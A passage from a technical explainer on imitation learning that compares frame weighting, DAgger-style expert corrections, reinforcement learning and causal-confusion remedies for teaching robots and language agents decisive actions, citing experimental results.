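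Rules are less precise in a different way, but they take almost no work to apply. In *PDRVLA*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) train a robot model on more than four million trajectories from public datasets. They take about eight evenly spaced frames per second as starting points for training examples and add every frame at which the command to the gripper or hand changes. In a recording at 30 frames per second, the evenly spaced frames alone would miss about three quarters of those changes. When they later adapt the model to a particular benchmark, they use all valid frames instead.

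A more radical option is to remove the filler from the prediction problem. In *TGM-VLA*, Pu, Jiang and Yang (2026) train a policy that looks at the scene and predicts only the next keyframe, meaning the gripper's next pose and whether it should be open or closed. A conventional motion planner then moves the arm there. Their simulated tests allowed at most 25 predictions per task. A missing grasp is easier to detect in an average over ten or twenty predictions than in one over hundreds of frames.

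This works best when the scene stays still while the robot performs its task. While a car waits at a red light, its next waypoint remains on the far side of the junction, so the policy still has to learn when to go.

Waypoints also make success depend heavily on how they are chosen. With keyframes from the usual procedure, Pu and colleagues' policy never emptied a dishwasher, because the planner's path between two poses caused collisions. Adding safe intermediate poses by hand raised success to 36%. Success at wiping a desk also rose from 0% to 34% once they added keyframes along the zigzag. Wiping consists of the motion between the endpoints, so a method that treats that motion as unimportant discards what the robot needs to learn.

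### Balancing whole behaviors

So far the weights have applied to moments within a demonstration. The same problem occurs between kinds of demonstration, when a dataset shows one behavior often and another seldom. Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, write the cloning loss as a sum over behaviors:

L = Σᵢ ρᵢ Lᵢ

The overall loss L is the sum of ρᵢLᵢ over all behaviors, where ρᵢ is the share of the data that shows behavior i and Lᵢ is the policy's average loss on that behavior. Since no term can be larger than the total, Lᵢ is at most L/ρᵢ. If the overall loss is 0.01, a behavior that makes up half the data can have a loss of at most 0.02, while one that makes up 2% can have a loss as high as 0.5.

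Parekh and colleagues taught a simulated robot arm to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. When they cut the demonstrations for one position to 9 and gave the other two 27 each, the policy did significantly worse at that position than when all three had 21. Repeating the 9 demonstrations until the three positions had equal shares of the training data mostly made up the loss, but this failed for the block on the right, where a switch often obstructs the arm. They think the policy overfitted to the few examples it had. Giving an example more weight doesn't add variety, which the harder behavior seems to have needed.

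Equal weights may not be right either. Parekh and colleagues compare dropping a ball into a large bin with throwing it at a moving target. A policy could copy both equally well and still succeed only at the first. Setting the weights properly would require measuring success at each task, which usually means running the policy.

Large robot projects often compromise on how much weight to give rare tasks. Choghari and colleagues sampled each task in proportion to the square root of its number of frames, so a task with a hundred times as many frames came up ten times as often. They also trained a model without the rarer skills, such as folding cloth, inserting parts and using tools, and tested it on a real robot. With the same number of training steps, success over 150 trials fell from 24.7% to 14.0%. This is evidence that the data need to include rare behaviors, but it does not test the weighting,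 because both training runs used the same rule.

### When extra weight does harm

Giving decisive steps more weight leaves less for the others. Wen and colleagues found that very steep weights made the policy fit ordinary frames so poorly that the car sometimes failed to stay in its lane. Ordinary steps, such as steering along a straight road, can safely get less weight only while the errors on them stay small. Wen and colleagues report that suitable weights were easy to find and that the same settings worked in several environments. But they found those settings by testing in a simulator, and someone with only recordings would not know when the weights had become too steep.

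A second danger is that a score for surprising actions also picks out mistakes. If a demonstrator's hand slips, the slip is hard to predict from earlier actions, so it gets extra weight. Wen and colleagues raise this possibility but did not observe it. Parekh and colleagues show a closely related failure with an existing method, Re-Mix. It gives more weight to any group of demonstrations on which the policy does worse than a reference policy trained on the same data without weights.

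When a third of the block-picking demonstrations were poor, Re-Mix raised their share of the weight from 33% to 53%, and the policy succeeded less often than with no reweighting. Parekh and colleagues then replaced Re-Mix's reference with an estimate of the lowest loss that any mix of the data could achieve on each group. This cut the poor demonstrations' share to 6%, and the policy did better than the unweighted one. Their method still needs someone to sort the demonstrations into groups first.

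Oversampling keyframes can conceal such problems. Pu and colleagues describe a common procedure for training waypoint policies that adds all the later keyframes to the training set again each time it adds an ordinary frame. In a task with five keyframes and four sampled frames before each, the first keyframe would be the target 4 times and the last one 20 times. The policy therefore gets the most practice at the end of the task, which it reaches only if the beginning goes well.

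When Pu and colleagues removed the duplicates, performance initially got worse. On simple tasks, success climbed to 100% and then fell to between 60% and 70%, while on some complex tasks the policy learned almost nothing. The duplicates had been diluting bad examples. Many of these were frames recorded so close to the next keyframe that the correct action involved almost no movement, so the robot learned from them to stay nearly still. Filtering them out brought the simple tasks to a stable 100%. After further repairs, the training set took up 62 GB instead of 411 GB, and training took one day instead of five.

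This result can support either side. The extra weight on keyframes protected the policy from bad data, but cleaning the data worked better and made most of the extra copies unnecessary.

### Whether large networks respond to weights

A more basic doubt is whether weights do anything in a network large enough to fit all its training data. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favored one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often a network labeled an image "dog".

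The explanation comes from the theory of simpler networks. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can lower the log loss further only by becoming more confident. The examples closest to the boundary between the classes then dominate the loss, and the boundary settles in the middle of the widest gap. The gap's position depends on the examples themselves, not on how heavily each is weighted. In line with this, removing some of the training images shifted the networks' answers, and reweighting the rest did not undo the shift.

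Later work has mostly refined this result. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains the fading mathematically. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes it partly to the choice of loss. When the loss fell more slowly as confidence grew, weights improved accuracy on imbalanced image data, even in networks that fit every training example.

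Stopping training early also preserves the effect of the weights, and penalizing large parameters partly preserves it. But *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the size of the effect then depends on settings unrelated to the weights. An engineer who gives a step a weight of 5 does not really know how much extra influence it will have.

This doubt and the copycat inequality apply under different conditions. The inequality holds only if the best policy's loss is above the copycat's, and therefore above zero. If a network can fit every frame exactly, its loss is zero whether or not the frames are weighted, and the copycat has no advantage to remove. Weighting matters when the network can't fit every frame, or hasn't yet. Byrd and Lipton found that a language model usually trained for three or four passes needed more than a hundred before the effect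 of weighting settled. Yu and colleagues' robot model builds on a pretrained model with four billion parameters, and it still did much better when training favored the informative frames.

Byrd and Lipton's experiments also involved classification, while many robot policies predict continuous actions with other losses. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the driving and robot findings. It gives more reason to doubt that the same weights will keep working with larger networks and longer training.

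### Weights that depend on the action change the optimum

The most serious objection applies even with unlimited data and a perfect network. Suppose the weight w(o, a) depends on both the observation and the demonstrator's action. The policy that minimizes the weighted log loss is then

π(a | o) = w(o, a) π*(a | o) / Σ_b w(o, b) π*(b | o)

where π* is the demonstrator and the sum runs over all possible actions b. If the weight depends only on the observation, it cancels, and the best policy is still an exact copy of the demonstrator. If it depends on the action, the best policy takes the favored actions more often than the demonstrator did.

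In the example of the button on an unchanging screen, the correct probability of pressing was 0.049 on every frame. If the frames with a press get a weight of 20, it becomes

20 × 0.049 / (20 × 0.049 + 0.951) ≈ 0.51

The added weight makes a policy that takes the most likely action press on the first frame instead of waiting forever. It switches directly from one behavior to the other at a weight of 19.5, so no weight makes it wait roughly as long as the demonstrator did. With the added weight, a policy that samples its actions would press after about 2 frames on average, while the demonstrator took 20.5. Weighting cannot supply the information the policy lacks about when to press.

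The changepoint score of Wen and colleagues depends on the action in this way. If two frames follow the same history and the driver waits in one and pulls away in the other, the second gets the higher score. This does no harm when the traffic light is clearly visible in the camera images, because the driver's action is certain in each frame and the weights don't change the predicted probabilities. But suppose the light isn't visible, so that 300 frames of waiting and one frame of pulling away all look the same. Giving the frame of pulling away a weight of 5 raises the predicted probability of that action from 0.3% to 1.6%. With a weight above 300, pulling away would become the most likely action at every red light.

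This may be one reason weighting by action frequency did so badly in CARLA, since those weights depend only on the action. Yu and colleagues' frame selection also favors frames in which the gripper opens or closes. If the images don't show when the object is in position, the gripper will probably close too early, so a test of such a policy should count early grasps as well as missed ones.

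## The view that the learner needs correction in situations it creates

Weighting can increase the influence of recorded steps, but it can't add actions that are missing from the data. Demonstrations contain very few examples of recovering from trouble because the expert seldom gets into it. The remedy in this view is to collect the expert's actions in the situations that the learner's mistakes create.

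Ross and colleagues saw this problem in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance away. The policy trained on its play often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there. The recordings contained plenty of jumps, but none from that position, and more recordings of the expert did not help. In a racing game with a track that floats in space, training on more laps by a human driver did not make the policy fall off less often either. The laps were nearly all alike, so they didn't show how to recover from a mistake.

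### How DAgger works

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed for this problem. It works in rounds:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these situations and answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
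5. Repeat from step 2, and finally keep the policy that does best in a validation test.

In one version, the expert also takes control on a random share of the steps, and this share shrinks each round. Without the expert's help, an early policy that can barely do the task may fill the dataset with situations a better policy would never reach.

In the example of the car at the red light, the copycat policy was wrong on 1 of the 400 frames in the driver's recording. When it drives, it waits through the 300 red frames and then through 100 green ones. The expert labels every green frame "throttle", so the copycat is wrong on 100 more frames. Its average loss over the combined 800 frames is 101/800, or about 0.126, which is about fifty times what it was. The policy made these green frames common by getting stuck in them, so nobody had to choose a weight for them.

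But the same example counts against the diagnosis, because the car makes its first mistake before any distribution shift. Correction would probably still fix the mistake, by increasing the number of examples of pulling away from a green light from one to a hundred.

Ross and colleagues prove that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies has an error rate, in the situations it creates, close to the lowest that any available policy could achieve over all the situations collected. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly convex, which is generally not true when training a neural network. The guarantee also depends on how good the best available policy is. If the camera doesn't show the traffic light, neither more rounds nor extra weight can supply the missing information.

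In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 frames. After 15 rounds, the policy never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., DAgger learned to get past obstacles and covered about 3,000 units of a course roughly 4,250 units long. It did slightly better when the expert shared control in the early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that, without this help, too much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

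DAgger was also tested on a program that read handwritten words one letter at a time. The program got 82% of letters right when it ignored the previous letter. Training it with the correct previous letter as an input, a simple case of teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6%. DAgger, which trained it with its own guesses of the previous letter as inputs, reached 85.5%.

### Takeovers show when an action mattered

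DAgger is hard for a human expert, who has to give the right steering angle for every frame while the policy drives, without feeling how the car responds. HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), published in 2019, lets the expert watch and take control when the policy seems about to fail. The takeover provides the right actions and marks the moment as important, so nobody has to search the recordings for keyframes.

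This fits the definition of a decisive action well, because a person steps in when they expect this particular policy to spoil the task if it continues. They are therefore judging the action by what the policy will do next.

Later methods used the timing of takeovers to set training weights. Intervention-weighted regression, from 2020, sampled the human's steps more often so that they had as much influence as the rest of the data. Sirius, from 2022, also reduced the weight of the robot's steps just before a takeover, since those steps had probably caused the problem. Both methods reweight the loss using a person's decision to take over instead of a changepoint score.

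*RaC* (2025) gives operators stricter rules for correcting robots on long tasks. Each takeover must include a recovery, which returns the robot to a familiar position, and a correction, which completes the part of the task that was going wrong. The episode then ends. The training data includes only the human's steps from episodes with a takeover, and all steps from episodes without one.

### Corrections and practice in π*0.6

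The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on the results of its own attempts. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The method, RECAP, starts with a policy trained on demonstrations. The robots then attempt the task, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an operator sometimes takes over to correct mistakes.

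A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success. Its output V is the negative of that number, and failed attempts get a very low value. RECAP then calculates an advantage for each action, which measures whether the next N steps went better than expected:

A = −N + V(N steps later) − V(now)

Amin and colleagues use N = 50. If the value function predicts 300 remaining steps now and 230 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first prediction. If the robot instead drops the cup and the prediction rises to 400, the advantage is −150.

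The policy trains on all the attempts, including the bad ones, with an extra text input that labels each action's advantage as positive or negative. The cutoff is usually set so that about 40% of the robot's own data counts as positive. When the robot works, the input is always set to "positive" so that the policy produces the kind of action that went well. Human corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops, follows the same rule. The rule assumes that operators correct well, so their mistakes also get a positive label.

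| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied laundry | 450 | 287 | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Espresso | 414 | 429 | Successes per hour more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Boxes (per round) | 600 | 360 | Successes per hour doubled after two rounds |
| T-shirts and shorts (per round) | 300 | None | Successes per hour rose by 50% after two rounds |

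The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. Amin and colleagues report corrections in episodes, not hours. If every episode with a takeover had run to the tests' time limit, the total would be about 40 hours for laundry, 24 for espresso and 60 per round for boxes. The operators would have been in control for only part of that time.

These results don't show how much the corrections contributed, because the tasks with takeovers also used hundreds of attempts without takeovers. Performance on the T-shirt task improved without corrections. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the earlier policy often failed. It succeeded 97% of the time. The main text attributes this to reinforcement learning without intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same test.

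Amin and colleagues also used the T-shirt data to compare RECAP with advantage-weighted regression, which gives actions with a higher advantage more weight in the loss. The robot succeeded reasonably often with that method, but it worked much more slowly than with RECAP. So when both methods had the same information about which actions went well, providing it as an input worked better than using it as a weight.

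### Language agents that start badly and get help

A language model working as an agent has a similar problem. It may spend many turns searching files, running commands and editing code, and its earlier turns become part of its input. If it begins by looking in the wrong file, its input soon contains a history that no expert would have produced.

In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) let a student model start fixing a software bug, then handed the task to a stronger expert model at a randomly chosen turn. In one run, the student searched for the bug for 29 turns without success before the expert found and fixed it. The researchers trained only on runs whose final code passed the tests. They masked the student's turns from the loss, so those turns served as context but the model was not trained to produce them.

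A student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, before this training. Training on another 3,000 complete expert runs raised that to 36.0%. Training instead on 2,000 expert runs and 961 corrected ones raised it to 40.0%, or 20 more problems solved with about the same amount of data. The handover came at a random turn, so its timing contained no information about which moments mattered. The gain must have come from the situations the student created and from what the expert did in them.

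Without masking, this model's success rate fell to 31.8%, which canceled almost the entire benefit. Masking made no difference for a smaller student with 7 billion parameters.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-Based Agents with Synthetic Self-Reflected Trajectories and Partial Masking*, make the correction look like the agent's own. A stronger model checks each step as the agent works. When it finds a mistake, it writes a first-person explanation of what went wrong and gives the right next action. The agent then trains on the complete run with this loss:

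L = −Σᵢ δᵢ log π(aᵢ | history)

Here δᵢ is 0 for a mistaken step and 1 for any other step, so the agent learns to notice and repair errors without learning to make them.

A small model trained on half of the available expert runs plus 708 corrected ones earned an average reward of 0.672 on simulated household, shopping and science tasks, compared with 0.636 for a model trained on all the expert runs. Without masking, the average was 0.665, so masking helped only slightly overall. On household tasks similar to those in training, the model scored 0.816 without masking and 0.716 with it. With two other base models, the whole method gained only about 0.01 over training on expert runs.

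### Labeling every turn, or scoring the student's own words

The use of DAgger for text goes back at least to *Autoregressive Knowledge Distillation through Imitation Learning* (2020), which applied its objective to training a smaller language model from a larger one. A related method, on-policy distillation, is now common. The student writes a response, and the teacher provides the probability it would have given each token. Training then reduces the divergence

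KL(π ‖ π*) = average of log(π(a) / π*(a)) over the student's own actions,

where π is the student and π* is the teacher. This is the reverse of the divergence in ordinary cloning, which averages over the expert's actions. The reversal affects which omissions are costly. Suppose there are two possible actions and the student never takes one of them. If the teacher takes that action 99% of the time in this situation, the divergence is log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats. If the teacher takes it once in a thousand times, the divergence is only 0.001 nats. On-policy distillation therefore strongly discourages skipping an action that the situation clearly calls for, but hardly discourages dropping an occasional one.

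Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, compared these methods on software problems. In their version of DAgger, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act on each turn, and the teacher is chosen less often as training proceeds. Whoever acts, the student is trained on the teacher's action for that turn. They also tried a version in which the student starts and the teacher finishes.

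| Training method | Who creates the situations | Whose actions the student trains on | Solved, 4B student | Solved, 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | – | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | Student | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning successful runs | Teacher | Teacher | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Student, scored by teacher | 23.4% | 26.2% |
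| Student starts, teacher finishes | Both | Teacher | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, turn by turn | Both | Teacher | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The 4B and 8B students have 4 and 8 billion parameters. The results are from the 466 SWE-bench Verified problems that the researchers could run.

DAgger's advantage over on-policy distillation was largest early in training. After about 3,000 examples, the smaller student solved 20% of a 100-problem sample with DAgger and 13% with distillation. Li and colleagues attribute this to a cold start, in which a weak student acting alone soon goes so far wrong that the teacher is scoring runs that can't succeed. In the form they describe, distillation also scores only the tokens the student wrote, so it can make a wrong token less likely without showing the student the right one. DAgger gives the student the teacher's action directly.

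In the same experiment, the smaller student learned one decisive action, submitting its code, through plain cloning, without any corrections. An agent that never submits fails regardless of the quality of its work, and every successful run ends with a submission. The student submitted on only 52% of problems before training, 97.6% after cloning, and 97.9% after DAgger. DAgger's corrections seem to have improved the code that the student submitted.

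### What corrections cost and whether people can react in time

Every attempt on a physical robot takes time, ties up equipment, and often needs a person to supervise and reset the scene. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions save money, but withholding help when the robot needs it can make the work less safe or leave it unfinished. The timing of a takeover provides a label without extra work only if someone is already watching. More corrections also don't guarantee a large gain. In the CARLA driving comparison, 120,000 expert queries raised success by less than three percentage points.

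Language agents can get corrections from another model, but many are unusable. Lauffer and colleagues found that 62.3% of runs with a handover succeeded on their first set of problems. On a harder set, 12% succeeded, so each usable correction took more than eight runs on average. Corrections also become outdated as the student improves, because it stops making the mistakes that the corrections start from.

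Whether a person can react in time depends on the failure. Someone watching a car sit at a green light has several seconds to act, and the right action stays the same. But the robots in the Physical Intelligence experiments carry out 50 commands a second. If an operator needs half a second to notice a bad grasp and take over, the robot carries out 25 more commands in that time, and the cup may already be on its side. The takeover then begins after the decisive action, so its data shows how to pick up a fallen cup instead of how to grasp a standing one. *RaC* helps by requiring operators to go back and complete the failed part, so that the recording also includes the grasp.

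Amin and colleagues describe further limits of corrections. Taking over from the robot disrupts the task, even expert operators correct inconsistently, and corrections do little for subtler qualities such as speed. They didn't use corrections for T-shirts because the robot had become almost as fast as the people who would have corrected it. They think corrections are mainly useful for fixing large mistakes and showing the robot solutions it wouldn't find by itself.

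### Reinforcement learning can amplify only what the policy already does

Reinforcement learning seems to let the policy learn from situations it creates without needing an expert. The policy attempts the task many times, and training raises the probability of the actions in the successful attempts. Unlike in cloning, the training signal depends directly on whether the task succeeded, so an action that decides the outcome gets a strong signal however rare it was in the demonstrations.

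But training can reward the action only after the policy takes it. Suppose success depends on one choice, and the policy makes the right choice with probability p. With the usual softmax output, the expected reward rises with that action's score at a rate of p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 when p is a half and about 0.001 when p is one in a thousand, so learning starts about 250 times more slowly in the second case. When p is zero, the rate is also zero and learning doesn't start.

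In practice, the limit is often stricter. GRPO, a common method for training language models, samples a group of attempts at the same problem and compares each with the group's average. If all of them fail, they all score the same, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In a group of eight, the probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 57% if each has a 10% chance of success, but 0.8% if each has a 0.1% chance. A cloned policy that almost never takes the decisive action is therefore a bad starting point, even if its average loss is very low.

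Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 1,000 hard mathematics problems. The model averaged 24.6% on four competition-level benchmarks before training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers left it at 24.5%. Cloning the expert's full reasoning lowered it to 16.6%. Cloning shorter versions of the solutions and then using reinforcement learning gave 17.4%, so copying first left the model in a worse position to learn from its own attempts.

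The experiment by Li and colleagues fits this pattern, since reinforcement learning barely improved students that began with low success rates. This evidence is weaker because the reinforcement learning used only 293 problems, while the other methods used 2,338. The robot results of Amin and colleagues are also consistent with the pattern, since their T-shirt policy already succeeded most of the time and improved without corrections. They note that their robots explore only through random variation in the policy and through human takeovers, which is reasonable when the starting policy already behaves sensibly.

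A successful run can still be a bad training example. When Lauffer and colleagues trained their larger student on its own successful runs, its performance fell sharply. Some runs in their data had passed the tests despite long loops of nearly identical actions. Filtering out the corrected runs with such loops removed only 3.6% of them, but raised that student's success rate from 36.4% to 40.0%.

Starting the model near the end of an expert's solution and gradually moving the starting point back can make success easier to find. In the comparison by Deng and colleagues, this raised the average score from 24.6% to 26.6%. Their own method also starts from the expert's earlier steps, but it rewards the model for proposing a next step whose text resembles the expert's, so the model can learn even when it would never have reached the right answer. This method averaged 27.6%, or 28.3% when followed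 by ordinary reinforcement learning. Much of the gain depended on leaving out problems where all the attempts earned nearly the same reward, since the average was 24.7% without that filter.

The method also complicates the case for correction. The expert always took the steps leading up to each choice, so the model improved without practicing recovery from its own earlier mistakes.

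## The view that the learner has missed the reason for the action

Weighting and correction both give the learner more practice at the right action, but neither identifies what the action was a response to. On this view, the policy at the green light has learned how the driver's actions follow one another, but not that the driver pressed the throttle because of the light. If the reason for an action is in the scene, like the traffic light, the learner has to connect the action to that part of its input. If the reason is in the demonstrator's mind, like the wish to get a cup from a cupboard, someone has to add the goal to the input.

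### The brake light on the dashboard

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two policies trained on the same recordings of a person driving. The first is given images of the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The second is given the same images with the dashboard covered. Both policies predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

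In the recordings, the brake light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking for many frames. When the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy itself brakes. If a pedestrian steps out, the light is still off, so the policy doesn't brake. This is called causal confusion, in which the policy responds to something that accompanies the expert's action instead of to its cause.

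Extra information can therefore make a policy worse. With the dashboard covered, the pedestrian is the best available clue. Uncovering the dashboard adds an easier clue, the light, which works in the recordings but fails on the road. An open-loop test doesn't expose the problem, but switching the light on by hand and seeing whether the driver brakes would. In causal notation, the policy needs p(a | do(o)), which describes how the expert acts when someone sets the observation o. Cloning instead fits p(a | o), which describes how the expert acts when o occurs without intervention.

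To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in five simulated tasks. In the Atari games, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without it or never matched them. In Pong, policies given the number had lower error on held-out recordings but scored worse in play.

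They also cite a driving experiment by Wang, Devin and others in the video game GTA V. Adding the car's recent path to the input improved the prediction score on recordings from 0.989 to 0.834 (lower is better). But the distance the car drove fell from 269 to 145, and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5, although this number varied widely.

### Finding the misleading input

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose finding out which inputs matter. They train a single network with an on/off switch for each of n input features, so it contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations. Pong, with 30 features, has more than a billion. They then have the network play with various switch settings and use a simple regression on the total rewards to estimate which features help. Alternatively, an expert labels the situations in which the policies disagree most.

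This method used rewards to find the right inputs in two small control tasks within tens of runs. In Pong, it kept the ball and the paddles and dropped the number. With expert labels, it outperformed DAgger in the two control tasks with far fewer queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in one task and tens of thousands in the other to reach similar rewards. This suggests that some corrections mainly show the learner which input to ignore. But expert labels didn't work in the Atari games. The method also needs features that separate the cause from the distraction, and mixing the features together lowered its performance.

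A later method requires neither an expert nor rewards. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023), Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues vary the system's starting state and use the results to decide which inputs to hide. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the method never hides an input that influences the expert. They applied it to two simple simulated systems.

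### Blocking the route from the last action to the next

For policies that receive several recent images, the misleading input is usually the previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) uses this knowledge to train a policy from recordings alone. One network turns the images into features that predict the current action, and a second is trained to recover the previous action from those features. Training penalizes the first network when the second succeeds.

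In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022), Chuang, Yang and colleagues divide the policy into two parts. The memory module sees the current image and the previous six, and learns to predict how much the driver's action changes:

rₜ = aₜ − aₜ₋₁

The policy module takes the current image and the memory module's internal features as input, and predicts the action itself. The policy module's errors don't affect the memory module's training, so they can't train the memory module to pass on the previous action.

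At the red light, rₜ is 1 on frame 301 and 0 on all the others. Repeating the last action doesn't help predict rₜ, so the memory module has less use for features that contain that action and more use for features that contain whatever signals a change, such as the car ahead starting to move. But averaging is still a problem, because a memory module that always predicts "no change" is wrong on only one frame in 400, just like the copycat.

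Chuang and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA driving simulator on 25 routes in four kinds of weather, without giving the policy the car's speed. The table shows the number of successful runs for each method, averaged over three trained policies.

| Training method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning from a single image | 37.6 | 13.1 |
| Cloning from several images | 67.1 | 34.1 |
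| Second network removes the previous action | 58.0 | 31.2 |
| DAgger with 150,000 expert queries | 69.7 | 42.7 |
| Changepoints weighted | 74.4 | 41.9 |
| Residual action prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 |

In many failures of ordinary cloning from several images, the car stopped for an obstacle, such as a pedestrian, and never started again, like the car at the green light.

The researchers also tested whether the policies were repeating their earlier actions. They took frames in which the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, and replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one, which made the car appear stationary. Although the current image showed no reason to stop, the ordinary policy switched to stopping in 40.9% of cases, compared with 23.0% for the policy with weighted changepoints and 16.2% for residual action prediction. Some of these switches may be a reaction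 to the unusual input, since a moving car would not normally produce a series of identical images. But the policies rank in the same order here as in the driving results.

One comparison makes the explanation less certain. When the memory module learned to predict the driver's previous action, which should preserve the shortcut, the policy still completed 47.0 runs in dense traffic, compared with 52.0 for the full method and 34.1 for ordinary cloning. Much of the gain may come from dividing the network, whatever the memory module learns to predict.

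### Whether causal confusion is a separate problem

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) argues that these failures are ordinary distribution shift. Confounding requires a hidden variable, and the paper finds none in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, where the policy had access to all the relevant information. With unlimited recordings that covered every situation, cloning would learn to brake for the pedestrian, because some frames would show a pedestrian while the brake light was still off. With limited data or too simple a network, some error remains, and the policy relies on a clue that stops working when the policy is in control.

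Their remedy is to run the policy in a simulator, see which situations it reaches, and adjust the training on the existing demonstrations to match. This needs no further help from the expert, but it works only if the demonstrator sometimes visited those situations. They also found that plain cloning did very well on common benchmarks, which they took as a sign that the benchmarks were too easy to reveal the problem.

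The two accounts of the brake light differ mainly in their recommendations. Under both, a policy will rely on the light if few frames show a driver about to brake. Spencer and colleagues accept, however, that when the cause is missing from the recordings, the problem is causal and unlimited data would not solve it. Suppose drivers avoid a bridge because the radio has reported it closed. A policy without a radio learns to avoid the bridge, and will keep avoiding it after it reopens.

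Such an error can be hard to notice beforehand. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) gives an example with a single choice of route, so mistakes can't compound. Under the original conditions, the expert scores 0.750 and two policies affected by a hidden cause score 0.721 and 0.688, gaps about as large as the noise in an evaluation. If the hidden cause shifts when the policy is in use, reweighting the data can't fix the policy, because the rule that fits the recordings is now wrong.

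### An action can be rare overall and common for one goal

A demonstrator's goal is a hidden cause too, but often someone can write it down. Suppose a home robot learns from 9,000 recorded moments at which a person stands in front of a closed cupboard. The person opens it 90 times. On 100 of the 9,000 occasions the person wanted a cup, and all 90 openings happened on those occasions. Then

P(open | at the cupboard) = 90 / 9,000 = 1%

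P(open | at the cupboard, wants a cup) = 90 / 100 = 90%

Without the goal as an input, even a perfectly trained policy gives opening the cupboard a probability of 1% on every occasion. If it always takes the most likely action, it never opens the cupboard. With the goal as an input, it opens the cupboard when someone wants a cup and leaves it shut otherwise. Giving extra weight to the examples of opening can't achieve this, because it would raise the probability of opening on all 9,000 occasions, including the 8,900 when nobody wanted a cup.

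In goal conditioning, the policy π(a | o, g) predicts the action from the observation o and the goal g. For language-driven robots, g is the instruction, and it can strongly control behavior. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (Jang, Choi et al., October 2026) tested this in a simulated kitchen where ten tasks were possible, keeping the starting position the same and changing only the instruction. When the instruction was for a different task from the one the starting position came from, two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T policy completed the requested task in 92% and 96% of 200 runs. With an empty instruction, the same policies completed that task in 3% and 5% of runs.

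### Getting goals from the recordings

Many recordings have no goal labels. Hindsight relabeling solves this by treating what the demonstrator actually achieved as the goal. If a person opens the cupboard and ends up holding a cup, "holding a cup" becomes the goal for every earlier step. *From Play to Policy* (2022) describes the usual form, which turns each recorded step into training examples

(oₜ, aₜ, g = oₜ′) for later steps t′ > t

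where the goal is an observation from later in the same recording. A 400-frame recording yields 79,800 such examples. Goal-conditioned cloning is then ordinary cloning with the goal as an extra input.

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced relabeling for reinforcement learning in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Without it, a robot learns very little from missing its target. If the robot pushes a block to the wrong place, relabeling treats that place as the goal, so the attempt becomes an example of how to push a block there. They found relabeling crucial for learning to push, slide and pick up objects when the robot was rewarded only for success.

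Relabeling also lets cloning use recordings made without a set task. *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019) uses recordings of people freely playing with objects through a remotely operated robot. It takes a random stretch of play and treats the last frame as the goal. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) found that relabeling also improved goal-conditioned cloning from expert demonstrations, but that learning by relabeling alone was inefficient when the learner seldom got past a bottleneck in the task. This limit matters for decisive actions because if a robot never grasps the cup in any recording, no later frame shows a lifted cup, so relabeling can't produce that goal.

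### Subgoals and plans

A distant goal may not determine the next action. Someone who wants a cup can open the cupboard with either hand, and *PLATO* (2022) points out that a policy given only the final goal can't capture all the ways of reaching it. One solution is to add a plan, a short code that the network learns to represent the next second or two of behavior.

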